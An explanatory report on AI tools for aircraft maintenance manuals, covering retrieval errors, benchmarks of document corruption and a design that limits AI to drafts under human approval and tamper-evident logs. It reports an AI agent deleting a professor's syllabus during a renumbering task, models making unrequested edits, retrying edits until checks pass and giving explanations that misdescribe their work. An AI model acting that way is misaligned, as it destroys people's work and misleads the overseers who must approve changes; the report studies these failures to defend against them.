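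NASA does not verify these reports, and a few cases can't show whether manuals have improved. More recent research may not settle that either. *Procedural Noncompliance in Aviation Maintenance* (Key, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022) reviewed why people fail to follow procedures and how to prevent it, but did not count the errors in manuals again. The 2008 percentages are therefore more useful as a guide to which defects to look for than as current error rates. Electronic manuals have probably made it easier to find the right page since then, but they don't supply a step the writer left out.

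### How an AI could look for a missing step

Suppose the manual for aircraft 120 reads: "Install the bolt. Tighten the bolt to 45 newton metres." The engineers chose that torque for dry threads, but the writer left out the step to clean off any grease. A greased bolt turns more easily, so the same torque stretches it more and clamps the parts harder. The manual's torque value, grammar and effectivity are all correct, but a technician who follows it could overload the bolt.

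An AI that polishes those two sentences will leave the gap and may make it harder to notice because the text reads smoothly. If asked to complete the procedure, it might add "lubricate the threads", a common instruction for other bolts but wrong here. The missing fact is in the engineering data or an engineer's memory.

To find such a gap, the AI has to compare the procedure with something else. For example, it could list every task in which a technician disconnects a flight control and flag those that neither end with a functional check nor refer to one. That search should have found the cable replacement chapter in the Beechcraft manual, and an engineer could then have added a reference to the test that already existed elsewhere.

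An AI with access to change requests and incident reports could also look for complaints about the same task. Three technicians might describe one problem as "wrench won't fit", "had to remove bracket" and "access poor", and a language model could recognise that all three may point to a missing step to remove the bracket. This would help most with widely used procedures, because there may be no reports about a procedure that is rarely used or whose users have given up complaining.

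Many apparent gaps will be harmless. Manuals often describe a common subtask once and refer to it from elsewhere, so the instruction about dry threads might be in a general chapter on bolts. The AI should look there first. If it finds nothing, it should ask the engineers whether the threads should be dry or lubricated, and leave the procedure unchanged until they answer.

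## Where AI is already used on maintenance documents

Airlines and manufacturers use AI to search maintenance documents, and some have begun using it to draft text. None of the companies below reports a tool that writes directly to an official maintenance record or a published manual, although one could be using such a tool without announcing it.

| Tool or project | Status | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
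| GE Aerospace's records assistant | Private preview, November 2024 | Reads records and reports gaps in them |
| Textron Aviation's TAMI | In daily use | Reads maintenance information and answers mechanics' questions |
| Delta TechOps' warranty agent | In use, 2026 | Reads log pages and purchase orders, then drafts warranty claims |
| Boeing's work package summaries | In development | Drafts summaries for mechanics |
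| Boeing's Dataliner | Announced October 2026 | Analyses airlines' technical and operating data |
| Airbus's agreement with Mistral AI | Signed May 2026 | Could help produce technical documents |

### Searching records and drafting claims

Leasing companies own many of the aircraft that airlines fly, and gaps in an aircraft's records lower its value. In November 2024, GE Aerospace announced an assistant for this problem, developed with Microsoft and the consultancy Accenture. According to the announcement, Alhart's *GE Aerospace Teams Up with Microsoft and Accenture to Unveil Generative AI-Powered Solution* (2024), the assistant reports an aircraft's status, lease details and any gaps in critical documents. The leasing company Carlyle Aviation Partners was the first to test it.

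GE claims that users can get records in minutes instead of days or weeks. A Carlyle executive made a similar comparison, but neither company gave an error rate. The most serious error would be to miss a gap in the records, because it could hide years of use on a life-limited part. A false alarm takes someone an hour to check in the archive.

Delta TechOps, the maintenance division of Delta Air Lines, uses AI to draft warranty claims as well as to search records. Delta's Alice Belcher told a maintenance industry conference that the airline's data on 1,000 aircraft and 2,200 engines was "everywhere and nowhere", according to Aviation Week's *Airlines Mull AI's Potential, Limits For MRO*. The airline built an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of steps by itself) to do the work of a warranty specialist. The agent finds the purchase order for a part, reads the relevant log pages and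 assembles the whole claim.

Belcher said that staff had spent 80 percent of their time finding information and 20 percent negotiating, and that Delta was trying to reverse those shares. The reversal is a goal rather than a measured result. Warranty claims are a sensible place to start because a mistake in one costs money but doesn't change what technicians do to an aircraft. The supplier paying the claim also has a good reason to check it.

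Textron Aviation, which makes Cessna and Beechcraft aircraft, has a chat assistant called TAMI that answers mechanics' questions in several languages. It draws on maintenance information that software has moved into a searchable store. Microsoft, which supplies the technology, quotes a mechanic who uses TAMI daily and compares it to a screwdriver or a wrench.

Speakers at the conference Belcher addressed disagreed about whether AI would erode technicians' skills. Stephen Snyder, a speaker from the venture capital firm SKY VC, pointed out that useful spoken reports often never reach a logbook. For example, a flight attendant may know that the screen at seat 12B is broken but miss the captain, who is hurrying home. Snyder suggested that software could turn such remarks into draft log entries, though he described this as a possibility rather than an existing product. This use would be much closer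 to official records because the software would write the first version of a record.

### What Boeing and Airbus have announced

Boeing (2026) announced Dataliner on 20 October as an AI-powered data platform for airlines. Boeing developed it with Microsoft to combine technical and operating data from whole fleets, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Boeing lance Dataliner, une nouvelle plateforme d'IA pour la maintenance aéronautique* (2026). Its goals include better maintenance planning and earlier warning of new risks.

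Dataliner will also be the common base for other Boeing software, including Maintenance Performance Toolbox. In a presentation, Boeing (2023) described Toolbox as a document management system that provides troubleshooting and task information. Technicians will therefore read their instructions in a system built on an AI platform. That doesn't mean the AI can change those instructions, but an airline should ask what permissions it has.

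Boeing already uses language software to sort logbook entries by component, condition, location and required action, according to the Dubai Airshow website. It is also developing AI-generated summaries for the work package, the set of documents a mechanic receives for a job.

This project is the closest of those here to AI-written maintenance data. A summary could leave out which aircraft a torque value applies to, so the risk depends on whether the mechanic still works from the full task card.

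Airbus's plans could affect the manuals themselves. On 28 May, Airbus (2026) announced an agreement with the French company Mistral AI. Airbus will license all of Mistral's products and can run the models on its own computers. One of the "potential areas" it listed for the work is automating the production of technical documents for commercial aircraft and helicopters. Airbus said work had begun in some of the areas but did not specify which.

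"Technical documents" might mean maintenance manuals, but Airbus listed them under industrial operations, so it could also mean factory instructions. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* reported that an Airbus AI specialist had since named documentation as one of the first applications. If that includes manuals, Airbus would still have to get each change approved under the European rules, whether a person or AI drafted it.

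### How retrieval-augmented generation works and fails

Assistants that answer questions about a manual usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation. Even if the index is up to date, errors can arise in the question, the search for pages or the written answer.

Most earlier tools for aircraft manuals searched only text. In an August 2026 study of the Cessna 172 manual, Ha and colleagues stored each page as an image so that the software could also search diagrams and tables. The software divides each image into small patches and converts each patch, and each token of the question, into a list of numbers. It scores a page by finding the patch closest to each token and adding up how close those matches are. It then sends the five highest-scoring pages to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

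In one case, the search failed to find the figure showing the installation of the GRS 77, a unit that senses the aircraft's attitude and heading. The question named the unit, but the right page was titled "Forward Avionics Equipment Installation" and did not mention it, so the search returned written procedures for the GRS 77 instead. The manual's numbering also made the figure harder to find, because every chapter has its own "Figure 201".

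In another case, the question was clear but the search missed part of the procedure. The question was about a caution for installing an avionics unit. The procedure started on page 333 of the file, continued past two figures and gave the caution on page 336. The search treated each page separately and did not return page 336. A technician who received only the first page might think there was no caution.

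The most worrying example is a question about removing a radio antenna. The search returned five wrong pages, including page 338, which had only a drawing of the antenna. The instructions were on page 337. The language model worked out a plausible procedure from the drawings instead of replying that it had none. Its answer left out the manual's first step, which is to switch off the master switch. It also began by disconnecting the cable, whereas the manual has the technician remove the screws and pull the antenna away from the fuselage first. A technician would probably notice that the cable was out of reach, but not that a step about electrical power was missing.

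### What the Cessna study measured

Ha and colleagues used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write the 400 questions and their reference answers from the manual. They divided the questions equally among procedures, diagrams, cautions and specifications. Two maintenance researchers and two certificated technicians checked the questions and rewrote any that were unrealistic.

| Type of question | Right page came first | Right page among the first five |
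|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 73.50% | 95.00% |
| Diagrams | 47.33% | 84.00% |
| Cautions and safety notes | 77.50% | 94.50% |
| Specifications | 77.50% | 100% |
| All 400 questions | 68.95% | 93.37% |

These are good results for finding a page, especially for specifications such as torques. But a technician who opened only the first result would have the wrong page about three times in ten. Real questions may also be harder. The AI wrote its questions while reading the manual, so they probably share more of the manual's vocabulary than a technician's question would.

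The software took about 17 seconds on average to find the pages and write an answer, at a cost of less than one US cent. Ha and colleagues did not measure how much time this would save technicians. They cite Jo, who reported in a 2026 study that a different search tool cut technicians' search time by 98 percent.

### Why a wrong torque can score well

The study's semantic similarity score of 87.20 percent comes from a sample of 100 of the questions and is not the share of correct answers.

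To calculate the score, the software pairs each token in the reference with the most similar token in the answer and averages the similarities. It then does the same for each token in the answer. The score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, and a score of 1 means a perfect match.

Suppose the reference is "Tighten the bolt to 45 newton metres" and the answer is "Tighten the bolt to 40 newton metres". Treating each word as one token, six of the seven match exactly. The numbers 40 and 45 appear in very similar contexts, so the software might give them a similarity of 0.9. The score would then be 6.9 divided by 7, or about 0.99. Even if the software gave the two numbers no similarity at all, the score would be 0.86. (Real scores would differ a little, because the surrounding words affect each token's numbers.)

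One correct answer in the study scored lower than that wrong one. The question was about the torque range for a half-inch tube with steel fittings, and the reference answer was "450 to 500 inch-pounds". The model gave that range in a full sentence and cited the table it came from. Its answer scored 0.8661, slightly below the average for all 100 answers, presumably because of the extra words.

The 87.20 percent therefore doesn't measure how often the tool would give a technician the wrong number. To find that out, someone would have to compare each value, unit and serial number range with the manual and count the mismatches.

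### What models know without the manual

A language model can fill gaps in the pages it receives with what it learned in training, so its knowledge of aircraft matters. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this knowledge in *CAMB* (2025) with a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models. Its seven types of task include translating maintenance terms, matching fault descriptions to manual entries and tracing the causes of real faults.

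The largest part of the test is 7,969 multiple-choice questions, most of them about particular aircraft types. One is about the location of a certain power control unit in the aircraft. The best model answered 68.87 percent correctly. The best scores were 61.88 out of 100 on the open questions and 58 on tracing faults. The models date from September 2024 to July 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

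The differences between aircraft may persist even as newer models score higher. The best model answered 82.45 percent of the questions on the Airbus A320's mechanical systems correctly, but no model reached 60 percent on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. Models presumably have much more text about the A320 to learn from. An airline that tests an assistant on its A320s therefore shouldn't assume that it will work as well on a rarer aircraft. Having the models reason step by step before answering didn't consistently help, perhaps because reasoning can't supply a fact such as where a unit is.

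Zhang and colleagues also tested eight models that convert text into numbers for searching, and found them better at matching similar meanings than at finding the right facts. In 50 real fault cases, the best model retrieved a correct cause only 32 percent of the time. In one case, crews reported that the weather radar displayed clouds in a clear sky, and technicians eventually found burn marks where the antenna joined its drive unit. The symptom and the burn marks have little meaning in common, so a search for one may not find the other.

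### When the procedure has no answer

Giving a model the whole procedure avoids search errors, but doesn't ensure that the model applies the procedure correctly. *DIAGFLOWBENCH* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 troubleshooting flowcharts for factory equipment, such as conveyor belts and robots, and 1,676 simulated conversations between an operator and an AI assistant. In half of the conversations, the operator stayed within what the flowchart covered. In the other half, the operator sometimes mentioned a symptom or fault that it didn't cover, or asked about something unrelated. The correct response was then to say that the procedure did not apply, or to ask for clarification.

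The ten models chose the correct next step 70.1 to 85.0 percent of the time when the operator stayed within the flowchart. When the operator left it, they made up a step in 2.2 to 8.6 percent of cases, but in 15.7 to 67.4 percent they recommended a real step from the flowchart that the operator's report gave no reason to take. They were good at recognising unrelated questions and worst with symptoms that resembled those in the procedure but had no branch in it.

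After such a mistake, the models chose the right step on the next turn only 1.0 to 9.1 percent of the time. The simulated operator followed a fixed script and could not object to bad advice. A real technician might correct the model more often, though an apprentice might not recognize that the advice was bad.

Performance improved when Gil de Avalle and colleagues rewrote the prompt for three of the better models to focus on whether the procedure applied at all, but those models still recommended an inapplicable step in 9.0 to 11.6 percent of cases. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Within the test, though, newer models were not always better. Meta's Llama 3.3 made fewer of these mistakes than either Llama 4 model tested.

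The same thing could happen with the landing gear bolt. Suppose a technician on aircraft 120 tells the assistant that the bolt hole is scratched, and the installation procedure doesn't mention scratches. The assistant replies, "Install the bolt and tighten it to 45 newton metres." The step is in the manual and the torque is right for that aircraft, but someone first needs to look up the damage limits in the structural repair manual. Software that only checked whether the step existed would pass this answer, so the software would also have to check whether the step was appropriate for a scratched hole.

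## How language models damage documents they edit

A language model that edits a manual may damage passages nobody asked it to change, whereas one that answers a question wrongly leaves the manual as it was. The risk of damage depends heavily on whether the model rewrites the whole file or changes only particular lines.

### Rewriting the file or changing named lines

When a model rewrites a file, it generates the whole text again, including the parts that should stay the same. If the bolt installation module has 3,000 tokens and the edit changes one of them, the model still has to reproduce the other 2,999 correctly.

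With a limited change, the model writes only the old passage and its replacement, and ordinary software swaps them without touching the rest of the file. *datasette-agent-edit 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026) describes the Claude text editor's tools for such changes. One shows the file with numbered lines, another inserts text after a given line, and a third replaces an exact passage but fails if that passage occurs more than once. This last restriction would help with the torque edit, because "Tighten the bolt to 40 newton metres" might appear five times in chapter 32, for five different bolts, and the model would have to quote enough of the surrounding procedure to identify the right one.

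The newest comparison of these methods is in *RevGuard*, by Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026). They had three small models make 30 short edits to documents in LaTeX, a markup language for scientific papers, and ran each edit twice. Between the edit and the save, they planted a fault, such as the deletion of a protected section, or changed the file to simulate an edit by a colleague.

| Editing method | Edits completed | Planted faults saved |
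|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Replace an exact passage | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Merge the change using Git, a version control program | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Edit under a fixed contract | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Edit under a contract that a second model has reviewed | 151 of 180 | 0 |

The zero for whole-file rewriting is not very reassuring because that method completed fewer than 5% of its edits. Replacing exact passages worked more often but did not help keep the planted faults out.

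The contract is a list of limits on the edit. A model drafts it from the user's instruction, and ordinary software enforces it. It specifies the document version, the files that may change, the maximum number of changed lines and the passages that must stay unchanged, word for word. For the torque edit, it might allow one new step and one changed serial number range in issue 6 of the installation module, and protect the 40 newton metre instruction and every warning.

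Git merged the changes without conflict in all 176 runs that reached the merge step, and 123 faults went in with them. It handled all 36 runs in which the only problem was that the file had changed in the meantime. For publishers that already use version control, a clean merge is no evidence that anyone authorised the changes, because it means only that the two sets of changes fit together as text.

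A contract can't ensure that the change is in the right place either. In another of the team's tests, a model had to change a heading but instead changed the same phrase in a comment above it. The software accepted the edit because it stayed within the set limits. Similarly, a limit of one changed line would not stop an AI from raising the torque of the neighbouring bolt from 40 to 45.

These were small models making short edits, and the researchers planted the faults themselves. The 132 saved faults therefore show what the method lets through, but they don't measure how often a model would damage a manual unprompted.

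### Files with hidden structure

A manual also contains markup that readers never see, such as the conditions that determine which aircraft a step applies to. In *DocOps*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on spreadsheets, Word documents, presentations and PDFs, which have a similar hidden layer. For each of 210 tasks, software checked whether the finished file contained the requested change and whether the parts meant to stay the same were unchanged.

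The best combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the coding tool Codex and written guidance on each file format, passed 67.1 percent of the tasks. The same model passed only 13.8 percent when it had to use a fixed set of document commands. Averaged over all the tools it used, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5 percent of single edits but 23.7 percent of jobs that drew on several documents. Some failures were timeouts or missing files, so a failed task did not always mean a damaged document.

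Jiang and colleagues describe three common failures. Models lost track of the document during long jobs and left pages in the wrong place. They accepted results that looked right without checking how the file worked, such as a spreadsheet with plausible fixed numbers where it needed formulas. An equivalent error in an S1000D module would be a correct serial number label with the wrong logical test behind it. Models also damaged the structure of tables, styles and headings while making the visible change.

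DocOps and RevGuard tested different kinds of restriction. Models did much worse in DocOps when a fixed menu restricted how they could work, but much better in RevGuard when contracts restricted which changes they could save. A publisher could probably let the AI use flexible tools on a copy of the module, then strictly limit which changes it can save.

### What DELEGATE-52 measured

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) examines what happens over a long series of edits, which neither of the earlier studies shows. The three Microsoft researchers built a benchmark called DELEGATE-52, with 310 work environments in 52 fields, from accounting to crystallography and music notation. Each environment has a real document, five to ten editing tasks and some related documents that the tasks don't require.

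Every task has an inverse. In one task, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and the inverse is to merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so nobody has to write a correct answer for comparison. Each edit takes place in a new session, and the model is given only the current files.

A similar test for a manual might convert every torque value to pound-feet and back. If the model rounded to whole numbers at each step, 40 newton metres would become 30 pound-feet and then 41 newton metres.

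The main measure is the reconstruction score after k interactions, where an interaction is one edit:

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ<sub>k/2</sub>)

Here s is the original document, ŝ<sub>k/2</sub> is the document after k/2 round trips, and sim is their similarity, from 0 to 100 percent. RS@2 is the score after one round trip, and RS@20 is the score after ten.

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate similarity measure for each field. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40 percent of the score, and the tips make up 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, while writing it as 0.2 kilograms does not. General-purpose measures were poor substitutes. On the harder cases, even ratings by GPT 5.4 explained less than a quarter of the variation in these scores. A token-matching measure like the one in Ha and colleagues' Cessna study did worst, though probably because it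 could process only the first 512 tokens of each document.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three best models lost an average of 25 percent of the content over 20 interactions, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a company that chose between them on a single trial edit could easily have picked the worse one.

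Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98 percent after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that score in 11 of the 52 fields. Python programming was the only field in which most models reached it. Even 98 percent would be far too low for maintenance data, because a module with 100 equally weighted torque values could score 98 percent with two of them wrong.

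Newer models have replaced the best of the 19 and would probably do better. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 percent between two models released 16 months apart.

### Why the losses do not compound evenly

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8 percent of the content in its first round trip. If each later round trip had kept the same share of what remained, the score after ten would have been 0.968<sup>10</sup>, or about 72 percent, but the measured score was 80.9 percent.

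Repetition probably explains part of the gap. Most environments had fewer than ten tasks, so the later round trips reused some of them. In a separate test, GPT 5.4 kept about 87 percent after ten round trips of one repeated task, but 67 percent when the tasks varied.

Differences between documents would also raise the average. Suppose half the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 6.4 percent in every round trip. The average is still 96.8 percent after the first round trip, but it is about 76 percent after ten, because half the documents are never damaged.

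The averages declined smoothly mostly because different documents failed at different times. By the end, 38 percent of Gemini's runs had included at least one round trip that lost ten points or more, and these sudden losses made up 86 percent of the total damage.

A short test is therefore a poor guide to a long job, even though the simple forecast was too pessimistic here. The pattern also makes the work harder to check, because a technical writer who finds the AI's first five revisions perfect may have seen only the good rounds before a bad one.

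When Laban and colleagues extended the test from 20 interactions to 100, the damage continued and GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7 percent. An aircraft manual may go through more than 100 revisions, but people check it between revisions, which the test did not allow.

### Longer documents and less visible damage

To isolate the effect of length, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 make the same edits to longer and shorter versions of documents in five fields. After one round trip, the model scored 97.3 percent on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1 percent on those of 10,000. After ten round trips, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9 percent. Irrelevant documents also did harm, and removing them raised the model's main score after 20 interactions from 71.5 to 77.8 percent.

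Both results support giving the AI one data module and its engineering source instead of a whole chapter. But the AI then won't have the other modules that repeat the torque, so the publisher's software would have to find those and send them to the AI one at a time.

The kind of edit also mattered. In a test of single round trips, GPT 5.2 did somewhat worse on tasks that involved splitting, merging or classifying content across the document than on those that changed particular strings of text. Regrouping a chapter's procedures by aircraft type is closer to the first kind of task, and correcting a torque value is closer to the second.

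Laban and colleagues also separated deletion from corruption. They counted elements such as the steps in a recipe, attributed any shortfall to deletion and treated the rest of the lost score as corruption. Deletion caused 70 to 73 percent of the damage by two of the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 percent of the damage by the two Claude 4.6 models. A second analysis, which labelled individual failures, found a smaller difference between models and more corruption than deletion.

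Checkers can find a missing step by counting the steps. If the AI changes 45 to 54, counting won't help, because the module still has the same number of steps, warnings and characters. Better models may therefore leave fewer but harder-to-find errors.

### Whether better tools would help

In the main test, the models wrote out every file in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models tools for reading files, writing them and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by an average of 6 points after 20 interactions.

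Simon Willison, a programmer, doubted that this was good evidence about tools in general. In the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, he wrote that reading a whole file and writing it back is "just round-tripping with an extra step". The models could have used code to make limited changes, and some did. GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.2 relied on code alone for about 40 percent of their tasks, and using tools lowered their scores by around 3 points. GPT 5.1 and GPT 4.1 did so for 15 percent or less and lost 8 or 9 points. The pattern fits Willison's objection, though four models are too few to settle the matter.

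Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* says the tools were simplified and did not represent commercial systems built for particular work. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and says such systems can reduce the damage by checking results and using specialised tools. This is plausible, especially given the RevGuard results, but Microsoft gave no scores for such a system on the same tasks.

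The benchmark has other limits for this purpose. Its 52 fields don't include aircraft manuals. Every edit has to be reversible, which rules out ordinary jobs such as making a warning clearer. The score also can't show whether the first edit or its inverse caused an error. In about one step in six, the model carried out only part of the instruction, which may have made the document easier to restore and inflated the score.

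The comparisons within the study are therefore more useful for manuals than the 25 percent loss, which does not predict how much a manual would lose. The comparisons support using short documents with little irrelevant text and running a new check after every edit.

### Changes nobody asked for

A model can also carry out an instruction correctly but make further changes that nobody requested. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small errors in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. Each function could be repaired by changing no more than two lines. In one case, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines, mostly extra checks and data handling, to fix an error that required changing only one line.

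Zhu and colleagues measured this by counting the tokens that a model added, removed or replaced, and dividing the count by the length of the longer version. They then subtracted the same figure for the smallest correct repair. The average excess was 0.195, so the models changed roughly a fifth of the code unnecessarily. Asking them to keep as much of the original as possible cut the excess to 0.131 and slightly increased the share of repairs that worked.

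Asking the model in the prompt to limit its changes therefore helps, but two-thirds of the unnecessary editing remained. The models also varied widely, and Claude Opus 4.7 made few excess changes even without the request. The test used code, where extra checks may do no harm. In a manual, an AI that corrects 54 to 45 and also improves the caution below it has made a second technical change, which someone must trace to an engineering source.

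Mistaken complaints are another cause of damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that AI agents damage correct work when someone mistakenly tells them it is wrong. In a change request, for example, a technician used to the older aircraft might report that the torque value of 45 for aircraft 120 is a misprint for 40. An AI that treats the report as fact will replace the correct value with the wrong one, so it should have to find the value in the drawing before it drafts a change.

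Even a trivial editing job can end with an AI deleting whole documents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, an AI agent running on Claude was asked to renumber pages and deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes. One accident doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to keep the archive of old revisions where the AI cannot write to it.

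### The errors that matter most in a manual

Most of these studies measure how much of a document changed. For a technician, the size of a change matters much less than which words it affects. The examples below are invented, and each involves only a small edit.

| Error | Approved text | Text after the AI's edit | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | Tighten to 45 newton metres | Tighten to 54 newton metres | Torque 20 percent too high |
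| Changed unit | Tighten to 45 newton metres | Tighten to 45 pound-feet | Torque about 36 percent too high |
| Dropped warning | Warning: fit the ground lock pin before working on the landing gear | No warning | The gear folds while someone is under it |
| Reordered step | Release the hydraulic pressure, then disconnect the hose | Disconnect the hose, then release the hydraulic pressure | Fluid sprays out at high pressure |
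| Widened effectivity | 45 newton metres for aircraft 101 on | 45 newton metres for all aircraft | Technicians overtighten the bolt on the first hundred aircraft |

Unit errors are most likely when someone asks the AI to make a chapter's units consistent. To convert a torque value, the model has to change both the number and the unit. If it changes only one, the result still looks like a normal torque value.

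A model asked to shorten a page may delete warnings, because they often repeat what an experienced reader already knows. Counting the warnings before and after the edit would catch a deletion, but not a warning that was weakened, for example by changing "must" to "should", or moved after the step it was meant to precede.

An AI can change the order of steps when it merges two procedures or splits a long one. Each sentence may be unchanged, so a check for missing text would not find the error. The checking software also has to compare the order of the steps, and an engineer has to say which steps can safely move.

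Widened effectivity may be the easiest of these errors to mistake for an improvement. The installation module's two tightening steps look like duplicates, so a model told to remove repetition might merge them and keep the newer value. The page would then be shorter and clearer, but wrong for the older aircraft. A contract could block that edit by protecting the older step word for word, but only if whoever set the limits knew the step was still needed.

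## Limiting the AI to proposals and logging what it does

Those errors can't hurt anyone while they are still in a draft. The document system should therefore use account permissions to limit the AI to writing drafts. An AI that has only been told not to publish might still try to do so by mistake, but the attempt will fail if its account lacks permission.

### How a proposed edit moves through the system

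The torque edit could go through six steps:

1. An engineer opens a job for the edit, naming the bolt installation module and the new drawing.
2. The system gives the AI read-only copies of the drawing and of issue 6 of the module. The copies stay the same even if a colleague changes the originals during the job.
3. The AI writes a list of changes. One item narrows the serial number range of the 40 newton metre step to 001~100, and the other adds the 45 newton metre step for 101~999.
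4. Ordinary software applies the list to a separate working copy, runs checks on the result and marks every difference from issue 6.
5. An authorised engineer compares the differences with the drawing, then approves or rejects the edit.
6. Someone with publishing rights releases it as issue 7, after the software has confirmed that issue 6 is still current and that the text is exactly what the engineer approved.

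If a colleague publishes a new warning while the AI is working, the AI's working copy won't contain it, and releasing that copy would delete the warning from the manual. The system should send the edit back to step 2 instead. If the reviewing engineer rewrites part of the draft, a colleague should approve the result, because the engineer has become one of its authors.

### Why the AI cannot sign, approve, publish or alter the log

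If the AI could use an engineer's signing key to finish jobs overnight, nobody could tell which signatures meant that the engineer had read the page. The FAA wants companies to name the people who may sign electronically and the documents each may sign, and an AI should not be on that list.

Approval is a second look by someone other than the drafter. An AI that misreads "101" on the drawing as "90" could easily misread it again when it reviews its own edit. A model from another supplier would be more independent and might be a useful extra check, but it can't take over the responsibility that the rules give to the design approval holder.

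Even a correct edit may have to wait before publication. For example, the manufacturer might want to hold the new torque value until the parts catalogue also lists the new bolt, and the AI may have no information about that plan.

An AI that could alter the log could erase the evidence of its own mistakes, even by accident, the way the agent deleted the law professor's syllabus. The software around the model should write the log, copying all of the model's inputs and outputs, so the AI needs no access to the log.

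### What the audit trail records

The details below are invented.

| Field | Entry for the torque edit |
|---|---|
| Document and revision | Bolt installation module, issue 6 |
| Text before | "Tighten the bolt to 40 newton metres", serial numbers 001~999 |
| Text after | "Tighten the bolt to 40 newton metres", serial numbers 001~100; "Tighten the bolt to 45 newton metres", serial numbers 101~999 |
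| Reason | New bolt, part number 7301-2, from serial number 101 on |
| Source passages | Drawing 7301, revision C, note 4: "7301-2: 45 N·m, S/N 101 and subsequent" |
| Model and version | The supplier's name for the model, its exact version and its settings |
| Instructions given | "Add the torque for bolt 7301-2 from drawing 7301, revision C. Change nothing else." |
| Checks run | Values match the drawing: pass. No gaps or overlaps between ranges: pass. All other text unchanged: pass |
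| Reviewer | The engineer's name and authority to approve this module |
| Decision | Approved without changes |
| Time | Proposed 4 May, 09:14 UTC; approved 5 May, 14:32 UTC; published as issue 7 on 12 May, 06:00 UTC |

The text before and after should include the hidden markup that determines which aircraft each step applies to.

The instructions field should hold the engineer's request, the standing instructions that the software adds to every job, and any pages it retrieved for the model. These should be saved even if the job can be run again later, because a language model can give different answers to the same request.

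Logging the exact version of the AI that drafted each edit lets the publisher act on problems it discovers later. If one version turns out to drop warnings from long procedures, the publisher can find and check every edit that version drafted.

The log should also include failures. If an edit passed the checks only on the fifth attempt, the reviewer should know, since the AI may have kept changing the text until it happened to pass. The log should keep rejected edits too, because ten rejections for the same mistake are a good reason to stop using the AI for that kind of job.

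### Why the AI's reason is not evidence

A language model generates its explanation in the same way as the edit, so the explanation may not describe what led to the number. The model could write "Updated to match the engineering drawing" whether it took 45 from the drawing or from a different bolt in the same chapter. Asking the model if it is sure only produces more text of the same kind.

A source passage exists outside the model, so someone can check it. Software can open revision C of drawing 7301, look for the quoted words in note 4 and reject the edit if they are missing. It can also check in the document control system whether revision C is current. It can't easily determine whether the note is about the bolt in the edit. A genuine quotation about a different bolt, such as one on the nose gear, would pass both checks, so an engineer has to read it.

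The engineer should see the passage in the drawing itself, with the surrounding lines. An AI could quote a torque value accurately but omit the next line, which limits that value to dry threads.

The reason in the table should come from the engineering change that introduced the new bolt. The log can keep the AI's own explanation in a separate, clearly labelled field, because it may help someone work out how a mistake happened. If the AI proposes a technical change that no engineer has ordered, the reason field should stay empty and the edit should wait until one does.

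### How chained hashes reveal tampering

A log is poor evidence if someone can rewrite it without being detected. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters, and changing a single digit of the text gives a very different string. Its designers also made it impractical to find a second text with the same hash.

In a chained log, each entry's hash depends on the hash before it:

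h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash of entry i, and h(i−1) is the hash of the previous entry. The chain begins from an agreed starting value, h(0).

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so the example below uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the entry and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 1.

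| Entry | Calculation | Hash | Hash if entry 1 is changed to 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI proposes 45 newton metres | 31 × 1 + 45 = 76 | 076 | 085 |
| 2. Engineer number 212 approves | 31 × 76 + 212 = 2,568 | 568 | 847 |
| 3. The publisher releases issue 7 | 31 × 568 + 7 = 17,615 | 615 | 264 |

Suppose someone later changes 45 to 54 in the first entry. An auditor who recalculates its hash gets 085, but the log has 076. If that person also replaces 076 with 085, the second hash no longer matches, and correcting it causes a mismatch in the third.

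A person with full control of the log could instantly recalculate all three hashes, and the forged chain would be consistent. The publisher therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash where that person can't change it, for example by sending it to a customer airline every evening. An auditor who gets 615 from the airline and 264 from the log knows that someone has altered an entry. The comparison would also reveal that someone had deleted the most recent entries, which the remaining chain alone can't show.

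(The toy function is easy to cheat. Changing 45 to 1,045 would leave every hash the same, which is why real logs use something like SHA-256.)

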